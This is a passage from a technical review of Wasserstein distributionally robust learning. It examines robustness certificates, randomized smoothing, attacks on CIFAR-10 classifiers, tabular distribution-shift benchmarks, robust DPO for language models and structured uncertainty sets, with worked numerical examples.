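In a test on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the method penalized each perturbation by its squared Euclidean distance times about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average image norm of 9.21. With this penalty, the search for the worst-case perturbation had a single peak for 98% of the training images. The network's test accuracy was at least 99%, and the certificate, plotted without its statistical error term, stayed above the worst-case loss measured on test images. When the penalty was halved to allow larger perturbations, the single-peak condition failed for more than 10% of the images, and the method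 lost its guarantee.

The penalty $\gamma$ also limits how large a shift any certificate of this kind can cover. The bound is at least $\gamma$ times the squared Euclidean radius. With $\gamma=0.37$, it exceeds 2.30, the log loss of a uniform guess among ten digits, once the radius passes 2.5. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, that distance changes each pixel by 9% of the range from black to white. A smaller $\gamma$ could raise the limit, but the search would no longer be reliable.

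A certificate that keeps labels fixed should not cover much larger shifts anyway. Sinha and colleagues perturbed individual digits by increasing amounts until each network misclassified them. The images that their own network misclassified often resembled the digit it predicted. If a ball is large enough to include 8s that have been altered into 3s but are still labeled "8", it contains distributions on which a good classifier should fail.

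The largest shifts they tested were in a simulated task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and no certificate covered them. They trained one controller normally and another against perturbed states, then tested both under changed physics in episodes of at most 400 steps.

| Environment | Normal training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
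| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The improvement is large, though the only competitor was a controller with no protection of any kind.

### Adding noise to the input

Kumar and colleagues get a certificate for any network by adding randomness when it makes a prediction. They published the work in 2023 as *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*. Before classifying an image, their method applies a random transformation, such as a colour change, whose parameters are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two images whose parameters differ by much less than $\sigma$ then produce nearly the same distribution of randomized inputs, so the network has nearly the same chance of being right on both. If the average shift in the parameters is $\varepsilon$, accuracy changes by at most

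$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\mathrm{erf}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big).$$

For a single image moved a distance $d$, $\psi(d)$ is the total variation distance between the two Gaussians, which limits how much the probability of any event can differ between them. Because $\psi$ is concave, the average of $\psi(d)$ is at most $\psi$ of the average distance. The bound therefore holds for a type-1 ball, in which some images may change far more than others. The bound gives the following for a network with 90% accuracy on randomized inputs.

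| Average shift | Largest drop in accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1\sigma$ | 4 points | 86% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 20 points | 70% |
| $\sigma$ | 38 points | 52% |
| $2\sigma$ | 68 points | 22% |

With ten equally common classes, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 10%, the same as random guessing, at a shift of about $2.6\sigma$. More noise extends this range but usually lowers the accuracy at zero shift.

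The advantage comes from measuring distance in the transformation's parameters instead of in pixels. One colour parameter multiplies the red values by two raised to that parameter, so a setting of $-0.5$ dims red by 29%. In a 32×32 image with red values around 0.5, this changes 1,024 red values by about 0.15 each, a Euclidean distance of 4.7. The distance in parameter space is only 0.5, which is one $\sigma$ if $\sigma=0.5$. The certificate can therefore cover a visible change to every image.

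The guarantee covers only colour changes. The distance between two images is infinite if no colour change can turn one into the other, so a blurred photograph lies outside the ball at every radius. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to labels.

On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues found that the certified accuracy for small shifts was often higher than an ordinary network's accuracy under random shifts of the same size. For changes of hue, the certified accuracy almost matched the measured accuracy of a network trained with the same kind of noise. Since the certificate works for any network, it isn't evidence for Wasserstein robust training.

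Earlier work on noisy inputs certified each image separately. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported a provable accuracy of 59% on ImageNet photographs for perturbations with a Euclidean norm below 57/255, or about 0.22. In an image of the usual size, 224×224 pixels with three colours, a perturbation at this limit spread evenly would change each colour value by about 0.15 of a brightness step, on a scale of 255 steps.

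A certificate of this kind also implies one for a limit on the average perturbation, since an adversary must move each certified image by at least 0.22 to make the classifier get it wrong. With a type-1 radius of 0.05, the adversary can move at most 22% of the images that far, which leaves a guaranteed accuracy of 37%. Using only the certificate at 0.22, the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero at a radius of 0.13, though counting images certified at larger distances would extend the guarantee.

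### What attacks rule out

An attack cannot prove that a network is robust, but the network's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy any certificate could guarantee. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attacked CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, average accuracy was 57.66%. With a type-2 Wasserstein budget of the same size, it fell to 45.46%. For Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5, the figures were 75.78% and 61.69%.

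Their type-2 attack uses a loss that stops changing images once the network misclassifies them, so the remaining budget goes to the others. With a standard loss that lacks this feature, the attack left accuracy at 79.00%, so a poorly designed attack can make a network look far more robust than it is.

Bai and colleagues also propose a fast lower bound on accuracy under attack. Let $A$ be the ordinary accuracy, $A_\rho$ the worst-case accuracy at radius $\rho$, $V(\rho)$ the worst-case average loss, and $W$ the average loss on images that the network already gets wrong. Then

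$$\frac{A_\rho}{A}\ \ge\ \frac{W-V(\rho)}{W-V(0)}+\text{an error that vanishes faster than }\rho.$$

For example, if $W=2$ and the average loss rises from 0.40 to 0.56, the ratio is 0.9, so an accuracy of 90% would fall to no less than 81%. The gradient penalty gives an estimate of $V(\rho)$. For 100 images on one common type of network, computing this bound and a matching upper bound takes about half a second, while a standard set of attacks takes nearly seven minutes.

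The proof assumes that small attacks rarely succeed, and the result holds only as the radius shrinks to zero. For some networks, the supposed lower bound was higher than the accuracy under an actual attack with a limit of 8/255 on every image. The bound is therefore only an estimate at this radius and does not certify accuracy.

Stronger attacks further lower the highest accuracy that a certificate could guarantee. Le and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 84.59% ordinary accuracy at a radius of 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 55.54% when every image had the same perturbation limit, 25.19% for type 2 and 12.89% for type 1. No valid type-1 certificate for this network could therefore guarantee more than 12.89% at that radius, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing. On ImageNet, at half that radius, four networks averaged 17.71% accuracy for type 2 and 8.84% for type 1.

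Training against a type-2 adversary can raise these figures. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) started with five networks that already resisted pointwise attacks, which have the same perturbation limit for every image. They then trained the networks for up to 20 more passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. The table shows percent accuracy before and after this extra training, with both attacks at 8/255.

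| Extra data in original training | No attack | Pointwise attack | Type-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| None | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Real images | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million synthetic images | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

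Accuracy under the type-2 attack rose by 1 to 10 points, but three of the networks became less accurate under the pointwise attack. Bai and colleagues used nearly the same type-2 attack for training and testing. Le and colleagues divided the budget differently, and on the three networks where they made a direct comparison, their method cut accuracy by a further 6 to 15 points. The figures in the last column are therefore probably too high.

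### Small shifts and average budgets

Defenders of small radii can point out that changes people can hardly see are enough to mislead ordinary networks. Even a guarantee limited to such changes would rule out a known type of failure.

They can also reply that a small average change can include some large ones. Kumar and colleagues give the example of lighting and weather, which affect some images much more than others. In the running example, suppose 1% of patients report their weight in pounds and the clinic records it as kilograms. A 75 kg patient then appears to weigh 165 kg, which is 6 standard deviations too high if the standard deviation is 15 kg. The type-1 distance is $0.01\times6=0.06$, and the certificate gives a loss of at most 0.42. This bound is informative for a large error that the clinic might well make.

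The reply works for rare errors, but if every patient reports in pounds, the distance is 6 and the bound is 12.3. Whether it works also depends on the type of Wasserstein distance. In type 2, if 1% of patients report in pounds, the distance is $\sqrt{0.01}\times6=0.6$, which is above the limit of 0.53.

Letting the adversary change some images more than others greatly reduces the accuracy of neural networks. For the CIFAR-10 network that Le and colleagues attacked, it reduced accuracy at the same radius from 56% to 13%. The adversary made the network misclassify a further 72% of the images, so it changed each of these by at most about 11/255 on average, which isn't extreme.

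## Do robustly trained models hold up under the shifts found in real data?

An attack searches the Wasserstein ball for the most damaging shift, so it tests a robust model on what it was trained to withstand. Shifts in real data aren't chosen to do damage. Robust training beats ERM in several simulations, but much of its advantage is present before any shift occurs. A comparison of 45 methods on natural shifts in tabular data found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

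### Contaminated training data

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, trained small neural networks on 1,000 simulated points with ten features. They replaced some training points with points from a shifted distribution, which had different feature values and a different relation between features and outcome. They tested the networks on clean data and on perturbed data with twice the share of shifted points used in training. The table gives average errors over 20 repetitions for networks trained with squared loss.

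| Shifted share in training | ERM, clean test | Robust, clean test | ERM, perturbed test | Robust, perturbed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.088 | 0.973 | 1.099 | 0.982 |
| 10% | 1.149 | 1.068 | 1.446 | 1.284 |
| 25% | 1.290 | 1.217 | 1.555 | 1.377 |

The robust network has the lower error everywhere, including in the top row, where nothing is shifted. On the perturbed test, its error is lower by 0.117 with no shift and by 0.178 when a quarter of the training points are shifted. About two thirds of the larger gap is therefore present without any shift. That part looks like reduced overfitting, which a penalty might also have achieved. The other third could be protection against the shift, although the robust network was trained on points from the shifted distribution and the test only contained more of them.

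The classification results, where the shifted training points had reversed labels, are harder to interpret as evidence of protection. With no labels reversed, the robust network classified 86.8% of clean test data correctly and ERM 77.2%. With a quarter reversed, the figures were 83.0% and 81.3%. The robust network's lead shrank from 9.6 points to less than 2, partly because ERM became more accurate when trained on worse labels. This is probably because the ERM network was badly overfitted and the wrong labels happened to reduce the overfitting.

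The perturbed classification test adds little evidence. When a quarter of the training labels are reversed, half of the test labels are reversed too, so any classifier is expected to be right half the time. The networks scored 50.7% and 49.2%.

Liu and colleagues also altered images of handwritten digits by masking a region, adding a bright patch to a corner or adding noise, and they swapped some labels between similar digits. The robust network was ahead by 0.4 to 1.2 points in 17 of 18 comparisons and behind by 0.3 in the other.

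Their theory cannot explain gains at these sample sizes. For Lipschitz losses, they bound the excess worst-case loss by a quantity that shrinks like $n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)}$, up to logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is the smoothness of the true regression function. With ten features and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is $-1/23$, so halving the bound requires about eight million times as much data.

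### A shift in a known direction

Robust methods do much better when the user can say which way the data will move. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) applies this idea to choosing where to run an experiment whose results will guide policy elsewhere. The method picks a fixed number of sites. An adversary then picks the population where the policy will take effect, choosing the one farthest from those sites in Wasserstein distance. The adversary can only use shifts of a stated form and direction, up to a stated size.

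One test uses the Tennessee STAR experiment, which found that smaller classes raised test scores. Bouyamourn draws 40 of its 75 schools as candidates, uses each method to choose among them, and makes the other 35 schools more disadvantaged than they really were. The table shows the average error in the estimated effect, in test-score points, for each size of shift, in standard deviations. The k-median method, a recent alternative, chooses schools so that every candidate is close to a chosen one.

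| Method | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein robust | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.61 |
| k-median | 0.37 | 3.83 | 8.97 |
| Stratified sampling | 2.58 | 1.75 | 6.11 |
| Random choice | 1.63 | 4.18 | 9.12 |

With no shift, the robust method is only 0.03 points worse than k-median, and with a shift of three standard deviations, its error is less than a third of k-median's. Bouyamourn attributes the small loss partly to trading some accuracy on unshifted data for robustness.

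Robustness may reduce accuracy by more than this when no shift occurs. As Bouyamourn acknowledges, the robust method was given the correct shift, and the competing methods were not. In a second test, on microcredit in Moroccan villages, the radius is set to the size of the shift that will occur, so when there is no shift the radius is zero and the method guards against nothing. Measuring the loss in accuracy requires a positive radius and an unchanged population. In the earlier regression example, a radius of 0.5 raised the error by a third under those conditions.

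The Moroccan test also shows that robust choices can still leave large errors. The original study found that access to loans raised yearly profits by 2,006 dirhams. Bouyamourn gives more weight to villages with less market potential, which turns the average effect into a loss of 723 dirhams after a moderate shift and 2,252 after a larger one. After the moderate shift, the robust choice of six village pairs misses the true effect by 2,181 dirhams, more than the effect in the original study, and the k-median choice misses by 2,517. After the larger shift, the robust choice misses by 1,660 and the k-median choice by 3,611.

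Bouyamourn calls it unrealistic to know the direction of the shift in advance and asks for further tests in which the user gets the direction wrong. But experts often know the likely direction. For example, when a trial excludes elderly patients, the treatment will be given to people older than the participants.

### Natural shifts in tabular data

Researchers choose the form of the shifts they simulate. To study other shifts, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with its own shift, from areas including finance, education and healthcare. More recent work has focused on shifts over time. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes the TabReD benchmark, whose creators argue that all tabular data are inherently temporal. They recommend splitting records by date, so that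 a model trains on older records and predicts newer ones, as it would in use.

The broadest evidence on robust methods comes from *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised and enlarged in August 2025), which compared 45 methods in 90,000 configurations on natural shifts between 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets. Robust algorithms performed no better than ordinary ones. The model class and the choice of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the penalty weight) affected performance more than the shape or radius of the robust set.

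This verdict covers distributionally robust methods as a group. It does not separate Wasserstein balls from sets in which the adversary can only reweight the training points, so it does not show how Wasserstein training compares. The difference can matter, since Hu and colleagues' result on classification error holds for reweighting but not for Wasserstein balls.

The finding about model classes does matter for Wasserstein methods, because these methods limit which model classes can be used. Wang and colleagues give LightGBM, a program that fits large collections of decision trees, as an example of a model class. A decision tree's prediction is constant within each region and jumps at the edges. The gradient of its loss with respect to the features is zero at almost every training point, so a gradient penalty has no effect. Sinha and colleagues' procedure needs a smooth model, which a tree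 is not. Replacing trees with a model that can be trained against a Wasserstein ball may therefore hurt performance more than the robust training can improve it.

### When the relation between features and outcome changes

Wang and colleagues found that conditional shifts were the most common kind in their data, whereas machine-learning researchers concentrate on covariate shifts. Conditional shifts cause two difficulties for a Wasserstein method, and the earlier one-feature example illustrates both. Its feature is 1 or $-1$ and has the same sign as the label for 80% of patients. Suppose the two classes are equally common and that share falls to 60%.

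The feature is still 1 for half of the patients and $-1$ for the rest, so the distance between the old and new feature distributions is zero. But if labels are fixed, matching the full distributions requires moving a fifth of the patients from one feature value to the other, a distance of 2, so the distance between the full distributions is 0.4. A clinic that sets its radius by comparing unlabelled records, as Lee and Raginsky suggested for a different kind of shift, would find no shift.

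The clinic would also need to know whether the relation will weaken or strengthen. The next table gives the expected log loss of the models from that example.

| Agreement in the target | ERM | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.778 | 0.696 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| 80% (no shift) | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.592 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.362 | 0.441 | 0.551 | 0.693 |

If the agreement falls to 60%, the robust model with radius 0.2 is the best possible model and beats ERM by a wide margin. A radius of 0.4, large enough to cover the shift, makes the model ignore the feature. If the agreement rises to 90%, every robust model does worse than ERM, and performance worsens as the radius grows. A benchmark with shifts in both directions could easily show no average gain from robust training. Ridge regression gives the same models as robust training here, except the one that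 ignores the feature, so it would face the same trade-off.

A benchmark that scores accuracy would show even less, because the first three models differ only in how confident they are. They all predict the label from the sign of the feature, so they have the same accuracy under any shift.

For shifts like these, the useful remedy is often more information about the target. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. This split helps in choosing between remedies such as reweighting the existing data, measuring a missing feature, and collecting new records where the model will be used. Its case studies, which predict employment from census records, always compare performance on held-out samples, so the measured drop does not include overfitting.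 The same precaution would have made the simulations of Liu and colleagues easier to interpret, because much of the robust network's lead came from overfitting by the model it was compared with.

### Changed group proportions

Some shifts change only how common each group is. They can seriously reduce the accuracy of models that do well on average. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies TabPFN, a network pretrained on many synthetic tables that can make predictions for a new table from labelled examples. In the paper's simulation, two large groups made up 90% of the training data and two small groups made up the rest. When all four groups were equally common in the test data, accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was about 31% in the worst group.

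The network predicts by weighting the labelled examples it has been given. For a typical patient from a large group, 97% of the weight went to examples from the same group, compared with only 23% for a typical patient from a small group.

Kim and colleagues retrained 0.016% of the network's parameters to make it robust to changes in estimated groups. This raised the 23% to 56%, and worst-group accuracy improved substantially on average across five tabular benchmarks. One of their two versions also includes a type-∞ Wasserstein ball around the inputs. But both versions depend on groups or subsets estimated from the data, so the gains are not evidence that a plain Wasserstein ball works.

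### Language models and changed preferences

People disagree about what makes a good answer, and the users of a language model may differ from those whose judgements trained it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such judgements. Each data point consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The margin is

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right],$$

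where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a response to the prompt, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the same logistic loss as in the diabetes example.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, put a Wasserstein ball around the preference data. They could not solve the min-max problem directly for a large model, so their algorithm replaces the adversary with Gao and colleagues' gradient penalty for small type-2 radii, added to the DPO loss. Good results would therefore support regularization as much as robust learning.

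The penalty also fits the intended shift poorly. It limits how much the loss changes when a data point moves slightly, but people with other tastes may reverse a preference. Like a flipped label, a reversal raises the loss by the margin $m$. With a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 if users agree with the training data and 2.13 if they disagree. With a margin of 0.5, the losses are 0.47 and 0.97. The smaller margin therefore gives a lower average loss only if more than about 23% of preferences reverse. A gradient penalty may help by keeping margins small, but other kinds of regularization can do this too.

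Measuring the distance between texts is also a problem. "Take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" differ by only a few letters but give opposite advice. Two good answers to the same question, meanwhile, may share few words. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, says that the transport cost in robust DPO may not match human judgements of similarity, and that conservatism can make the model less useful on average.

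Xu and colleagues created preference shifts with reward models, which are programs that score responses. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on preferences that favoured expressions of fear, then evaluated it as the preferences shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the evaluation preferences were close to the training ones and became much worse as they moved away. The Wasserstein version remained stable, as did a version based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives more weight to training examples with high loss.

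In another experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on equal mixtures of two goals, such as truthfulness and complexity. They then scored it on five measures, including three not used in training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

Their third experiment used standard tests of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The table gives the score for instruction following and the average of the other five tests, calculated from the paper's rounded scores. Where there were several settings, it shows the one with the highest overall average.

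| Model and method | Instruction following | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, DPO stopped early | 48% | 24.4% |
| 1 billion, Wasserstein | 52% | 24.6% |
| 1 billion, KL | 56% | 24.0% |
| 3 billion, DPO | 55% | 28.6% |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein | 62% | 28.4% |
| 3 billion, KL | 74% | 31.6% |

The Wasserstein version improves instruction following and leaves the average score on the other tests almost unchanged. The reweighting version gains more at both sizes. Xu and colleagues tested only the reweighting version on an eight-billion-parameter model, because the Wasserstein version took too much computation. These tests don't measure whether a model suits users with different preferences, so they are weaker evidence about preference shift than the first two experiments.

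The accompanying theory provides little information about such users either. For a simple class of models, it shows how quickly the parameters approach those that would be optimal for a ball around the true training distribution. The proven bound on the error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof would close the gap.

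### Learning a shifted task from a prompt

A language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is in-context learning, and the task may be unlike any in the training data. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, consider a Wasserstein ball of task distributions. In their theory, each task is a linear regression with its own coefficients, and the adversary changes how those coefficients are distributed. With high probability, the worst-case loss is at most

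$$\text{loss without a shift}+C_1\rho\sqrt{\frac dm}+C_2\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\Big(\frac1N\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $m$ measures the size of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the prompt. They conclude that the largest safe radius grows like $\sqrt m$, so doubling it would take heads four times as large.

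This model learned from ordinary regression tasks, without robust training, and the bound is a certificate for the trained model. The model is also far simpler than those used in practice, with a single layer and linear attention. The analysis assumes that features, noise and coefficients are Gaussian and that pretraining reached the best possible parameters.

Under these assumptions, the model makes the same predictions as ridge regression on the examples in the prompt. The penalty weight is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients in pretraining. Suppose there is one feature and both variances are 1. If a new task has a coefficient of 5, far outside the usual range, the model's estimate averages about 4.5 after 10 examples and 4.95 after 100. Examples in the prompt can thus make up for a shift not covered in pretraining.

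It is less clear why larger heads should help. The formula for ridge regression does not contain $m$, so two models that both reached the optimum would make the same predictions and have the same worst-case loss, whatever their head size. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ enters through a constant that limits how sensitive the loss is to the task, but the lemma behind it does not mention head size. Models that fall short of the optimum may behave differently. In simulations with less idealized data, Zhang and colleagues found that the safe radius grew like $m^{0.45}$, close to the predicted square root. They also tested 21 pretrained language models with up to seven billion parameters and describe the results as qualitative support. These models were robust only if they could learn from their prompts.

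### Comparisons with a tuned penalty

Liu and colleagues chose the robust method's radius from six values by cross-validation, but compared the result only with plain ERM, which has no equivalent setting to tune. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether a penalty with six possible weights would have done as well. For linear models with matching norms, this question can be answered without experiments because both methods search the same set of models, but for neural networks it requires experiments.

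Xu and colleagues come closer to a fair test. They stopped DPO on the one-billion-parameter model after two passes through the data, when it performed best, and they describe early stopping as a form of regularization. This version of DPO averaged 28.3% on the six standard tests, while the Wasserstein method averaged 28.3% with one penalty weight and 29.2% with the other. The advantage over early stopping is modest, at most 0.9 percentage points, and the comparison is between two regularizers because the Wasserstein method was itself a gradient penalty.

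How the settings are chosen can matter as much as how many there are. Suppose a method has 20 settings with the same true accuracy, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than the average by luck. If a researcher picks that setting on the test data and compares it with a single run of ERM, the robust method will appear to have a larger lead than it had in any of the digit experiments. Researchers can avoid this by choosing both the radius and the penalty weight on source data and using the target data only once.

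None of these experiments tested a model in actual use. Xu and colleagues took their preferences from reward models, and Bouyamourn altered the records of finished studies. The natural shifts that Wang and colleagues examined are closer to deployment, but they also come from existing datasets, where the outcomes are already known. A clinic using a model may wait months to learn who developed diabetes, and if it treats patients because of a prediction, the treatment can change the outcome.

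## Can the set of distributions be designed for large or structured shifts?

A defender of robust learning can blame much of the disappointing evidence on the default ball. It treats all directions alike, so it includes coordinated shifts that no clinic will see. Minimizing regret changes the criterion but keeps the ball. The alternative is to change the set so that it allows large shifts in plausible directions and only very small ones in others. The worst case over such a set could stay informative even when the set allows large shifts, but someone has to know which directions are plausible.

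### What the training data leave open

Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" in general. They state this in their introduction without proof, but a short argument supports it. Suppose a clinic's training data include nobody over 85, and the clinic will use its model in a home where everybody is over 85. In one possible home every resident has diabetes, and in another none does. The training data are the same either way. If the model gives a resident a score of $m$ for diabetes, the log loss is $L(m)$ in the first home and $L(-m)$ in the second. Because $L$ is convex, the two average at least $\log2\approx0.693$. However many patients under 85 the training data include, the loss is therefore at least 0.693 in one of the homes, although a model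 suited to that home would have a loss near zero.

The theorems of Sutter and colleagues apply when the user knows something about the target, such as that its mean age lies between 40 and 45. Many distributions fit that description, so Sutter and colleagues pick the one closest to the source in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and assume it is the target. If ages at the clinic are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, the closest distribution has a mean of 45 and the same standard deviation. The clinic obtains this distribution by weighting each patient by $e^{-\text{age}/45}$, so an 80-year-old counts 0.37 times as much as a 35-year-old.

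They then put a KL ball of radius $r$ around the weighted sample and train against the worst case in it. They prove that the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the target loss, except with a probability that shrinks roughly like $e^{-rn}$, and that no equally reliable bound is lower in large samples. The ball covers only sampling error, because the weights already correct for the shift. The finite-sample version is loose. If a record has only ten possible values and the clinic has 500 patients, 95% confidence requires a radius of about 0.13.

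Sutter and colleagues also prove that their method can produce almost any target that contains no kinds of patient absent from the source, provided the user specifies the right averages. Their proof computes these averages from the ratio of the target's density to the source's, so the user would already need to know the target.

In their heart disease experiment, they trained on 20 patients from a sample dominated by older men. They also gave the method the averages of the features and the label in the full dataset of 303 patients, to within 0.001. At some radii, it classified about as well as a logistic regression trained on the full dataset. Few clinics know that much about a future population, and they are especially unlikely to know what share will turn out to be ill.

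### Distance in a feature space

One way to enlarge the ball sensibly is to measure distance between the features a neural network computes from an image, rather than between pixels. A handwritten 7 on a patterned background is far from the same 7 on white paper in pixels, but a network that has learned to recognize shapes may give the two similar features. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) apply this idea to training data from a single source in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*. They repeatedly create examples that are hard for the current model but close to the source in feature space, and add them to the training set. They report better performance on several unseen domains in digit recognition and in semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image.

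They did this without target data by guessing which shifts were plausible. Such a guess can be right, and the limit above concerns only arbitrary shifts. They assumed that the target would differ from the source in ways that change the network's features only a little. This assumption fails if the network has learned to recognize 7s partly by their white background, because a patterned background will then change its features a lot and put the target far from the source in feature space.

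The method is also still a form of regularization. Volpi and colleagues show that for softmax losses, such as cross-entropy, it acts as a data-dependent penalty that, unlike ridge or the lasso, doesn't shrink the model towards zero. For a binary logistic regression on learned features whose definitions are fixed but whose values are unrestricted, a type-1 ball gives the norm penalty from earlier, applied to the regression's coefficients.

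The knowledge can also come from other datasets. Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that earlier studies have found directions $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ in which the features predict the outcome. Their method, READ, makes it more expensive to move a patient along these directions:

$$c(x,x')=\|x-x'\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^m\lambda_j\big(\theta_j^\top(x-x')\big)^2.$$

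For logistic loss with fixed labels, taking the square root of this cost as the distance, they prove that the worst-case loss is the training loss plus the radius times

$$\varphi(\beta)=\min_{\kappa}\sqrt{\Big\|\beta-\sum_j\kappa_j\theta_j\Big\|_*^2+\sum_j\frac{\kappa_j^2}{\lambda_j}}.$$

The regularizer is small when the coefficients $\beta$ are close to a combination of the known directions. For example, suppose distance is Euclidean and a large study elsewhere found that age matters three times as much as weight for diabetes. The table gives the regularizer for two models whose coefficients have the same Euclidean norm.

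| $\lambda$ | Age 1.5, weight 0.5 | Age 0.5, weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard ball) | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.35 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1.26 |

At $\lambda=\infty$ the first model has no penalty at any radius, so its certificate covers shifts of any size. But the certificate is trivial, because the allowed shifts can't affect the model's predictions. They must leave the external study's score unchanged, for example by making a patient one standard deviation older and three standard deviations lighter, and the model uses the same score up to a constant. If patients only get older, the new distribution lies outside the ball.

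READ is easier to justify as a belief about coefficients than as a description of how patients will change. The theory for future populations supports this reading, because it allows the coefficients, but not the features, to change between populations. Wang, Si and Liu prove that their confidence regions are more likely than the standard ones to contain a future population's coefficients, provided that the coefficients vary little along the known directions. This result does not bound the loss on a target.

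In simulations with 50 features, READ's average error on future populations was 25.7% lower than that of standard Wasserstein training and 16.0% lower than that of the best competing transfer method. However, the random changes in the coefficients were as large in other directions as along the known ones, so READ's advantage probably came from information about roughly where the coefficients lie, not about which way they would shift. The method can tune $\lambda$ by cross-validation on current data, but this tests whether the external study is useful now, not whether it will stay useful.

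### Moving patients and reweighting them

A Wasserstein adversary can change the size of a group only by moving patients. An adversary who can only reweight the data changes group sizes easily, but cannot create a patient unlike any in the sample. Researchers are working to combine the two approaches, and *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) is one attempt. In the version that Birrell and Shen study, the adversary first reweights the sample and then moves the reweighted data, with a limit $r$ on the combined size of the two changes.

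The combination also covers changes in class proportions, even when labels are fixed. If influenza rises from 5% to 20% of coughs and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is 0.14. A KL budget of 0.14 therefore covers this shift, which a fixed-label Wasserstein ball excludes at every radius.

It can also greatly improve the bound in the earlier nursing-home example, where the home's share of patients rose from a tenth to half. Average losses were 0.60 in the home and 0.267 elsewhere, so the overall loss rose only to 0.43, but the type-1 bound was 1.90. In KL divergence, the same shift costs 0.51. Let moving a patient cost $k$ per unit of distance. For logistic loss, fixed labels and unbounded features, the duality formula that Birrell and Shen use then becomes

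$$\min_{\lambda\ge\|\theta\|_*/k}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on patient $i$. With a dual norm of 2, $k=10$ and $r=0.51$, and if all patients within a group have the same loss, the bound is 0.44. It covers the nursing-home shift and, alternatively, a shift of all patients by 0.05 standard deviations. The minimum is at $\lambda=\|\theta\|_*/k$, where the first term is an ordinary norm penalty with weight $r/k$. The second is an average loss that gives extra weight to poorly predicted patients. Anyone could minimize this formula without assuming an adversary.

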